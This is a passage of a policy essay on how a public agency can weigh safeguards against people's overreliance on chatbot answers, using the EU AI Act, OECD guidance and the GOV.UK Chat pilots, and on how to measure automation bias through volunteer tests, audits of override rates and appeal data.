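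An agency can measure a chatbot's error rate without asking about anyone's beliefs, and it can usually judge which mistakes would harm people most. It can then add friction where the expected harm justifies it, for example to questions about repayments but not to questions about opening hours. This is close to existing rules. Article 14 requires oversight suited to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the OECD asks for guardrails proportionate to risk.

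The policy also involves a value judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to reject good advice, which suggests that lawmakers worry less about people who wrongly overrule AI. In the friction example, this means treating a harmful switch as worse than a missed correction. That may be right for fraud accusations, but a missed correction could be worse in a system that finds people who are missing out on benefits.

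One reply is that better systems may make people less careful. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an undated forum post, argues that accuracy creates trust and that trusting users notice fewer failures, so a more capable system is harder to supervise. Suppose a chatbot's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but people like Anna then accept 80% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. The chatbot makes half as many mistakes, but the number of right answers these people give up falls by only a fifth, from 35 to 28 per 1,000 questions. This is a reason to keep some friction for the most serious decisions, but not to prefer a worse chatbot.

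An overall accuracy rate can also be misleading. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time about people who have just started part-time work, and an update can suddenly change either figure. Errors also harm some people more than others, since a repayment that annoys one claimant could make another lose their home. The agency therefore needs to measure error rates separately for its most important topics and test the chatbot again after each update.

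This policy has the best support of the four, especially if the agency combines it with a single standard for results. The agency still needs to know how readily people accept wrong answers, but it can learn this from groups of volunteers without rating each claimant.

### What an agency could measure before choosing

Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take 'high-benefit, low-risk' approach to AI* reports the OECD's finding that most governments lack the processes to measure the results and possible harms of their AI as a whole.

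GOV.UK Chat had unusually thorough tests. More than 10,000 people used it in two pilots, experts and automated tools scored its answers, and 73% of app users surveyed found it useful. These figures show how good the answers were and how much people liked them, but not how many people believed wrong answers. An agency that relied on satisfaction scores could even make the wrong choice about safeguards, because users were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster answers, and friction makes a service slower.

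To measure overreliance, an agency could have the chatbot give volunteers some wrong answers in a test. The volunteers would read the same notice about mistakes as ordinary users and learn the correct answers before leaving. A second group would answer the same questions without the chatbot. If 70% of that group were right, but only 40% of those who saw a wrong answer were, the wrong answer would have lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Using a separate group avoids asking people to answer before they see the advice, which can change how they respond. The agency should never plant mistakes in the live service, where people would act on them.

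Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will require such a costly test for every high-risk system. A basic test would be a modest undertaking for a large agency. If 400 volunteers each saw one wrong answer and 40% accepted it, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

The agency could also ask the volunteers beforehand how much they trust it, then anonymously compare the results of the more trusting half with those of the less trusting half. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference would be about 10 percentage points. To detect a small effect of trust, the agency would need to test more people or show each person several wrong answers.

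The agency can use the system's logs to see how often officials override it, but the override rate alone doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes they catch. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 100. The first office catches 80 of the wrong ones and misses 20, while the second overrides at random, catching 10 and missing 90. To tell the offices apart, experts have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those where the official agreed with the system.

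Appeals have a similar weakness if people who trust the agency appeal less often. Suppose 100 trusting claimants and 100 distrustful ones each receive a wrong decision, and 10 of the trusting claimants appeal, compared with 20 of the distrustful ones. The agency would see twice as many mistakes among the distrustful claimants, although both groups received the same number of wrong decisions. It could correct this by rechecking some decisions that nobody appealed. It may also need to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum, since an overpayment can take longer than that to discover.

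Finally, the agency could record how often people open the official guidance linked in an answer. A link may reassure people who never follow it. In the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), testers treated the linked pages as a sign of credibility. If trusting volunteers accepted more wrong answers because they opened the guidance less often, the agency could quote the relevant rule inside every answer. That would help trusting users most, without requiring anyone to tell the agency how much they trust it.
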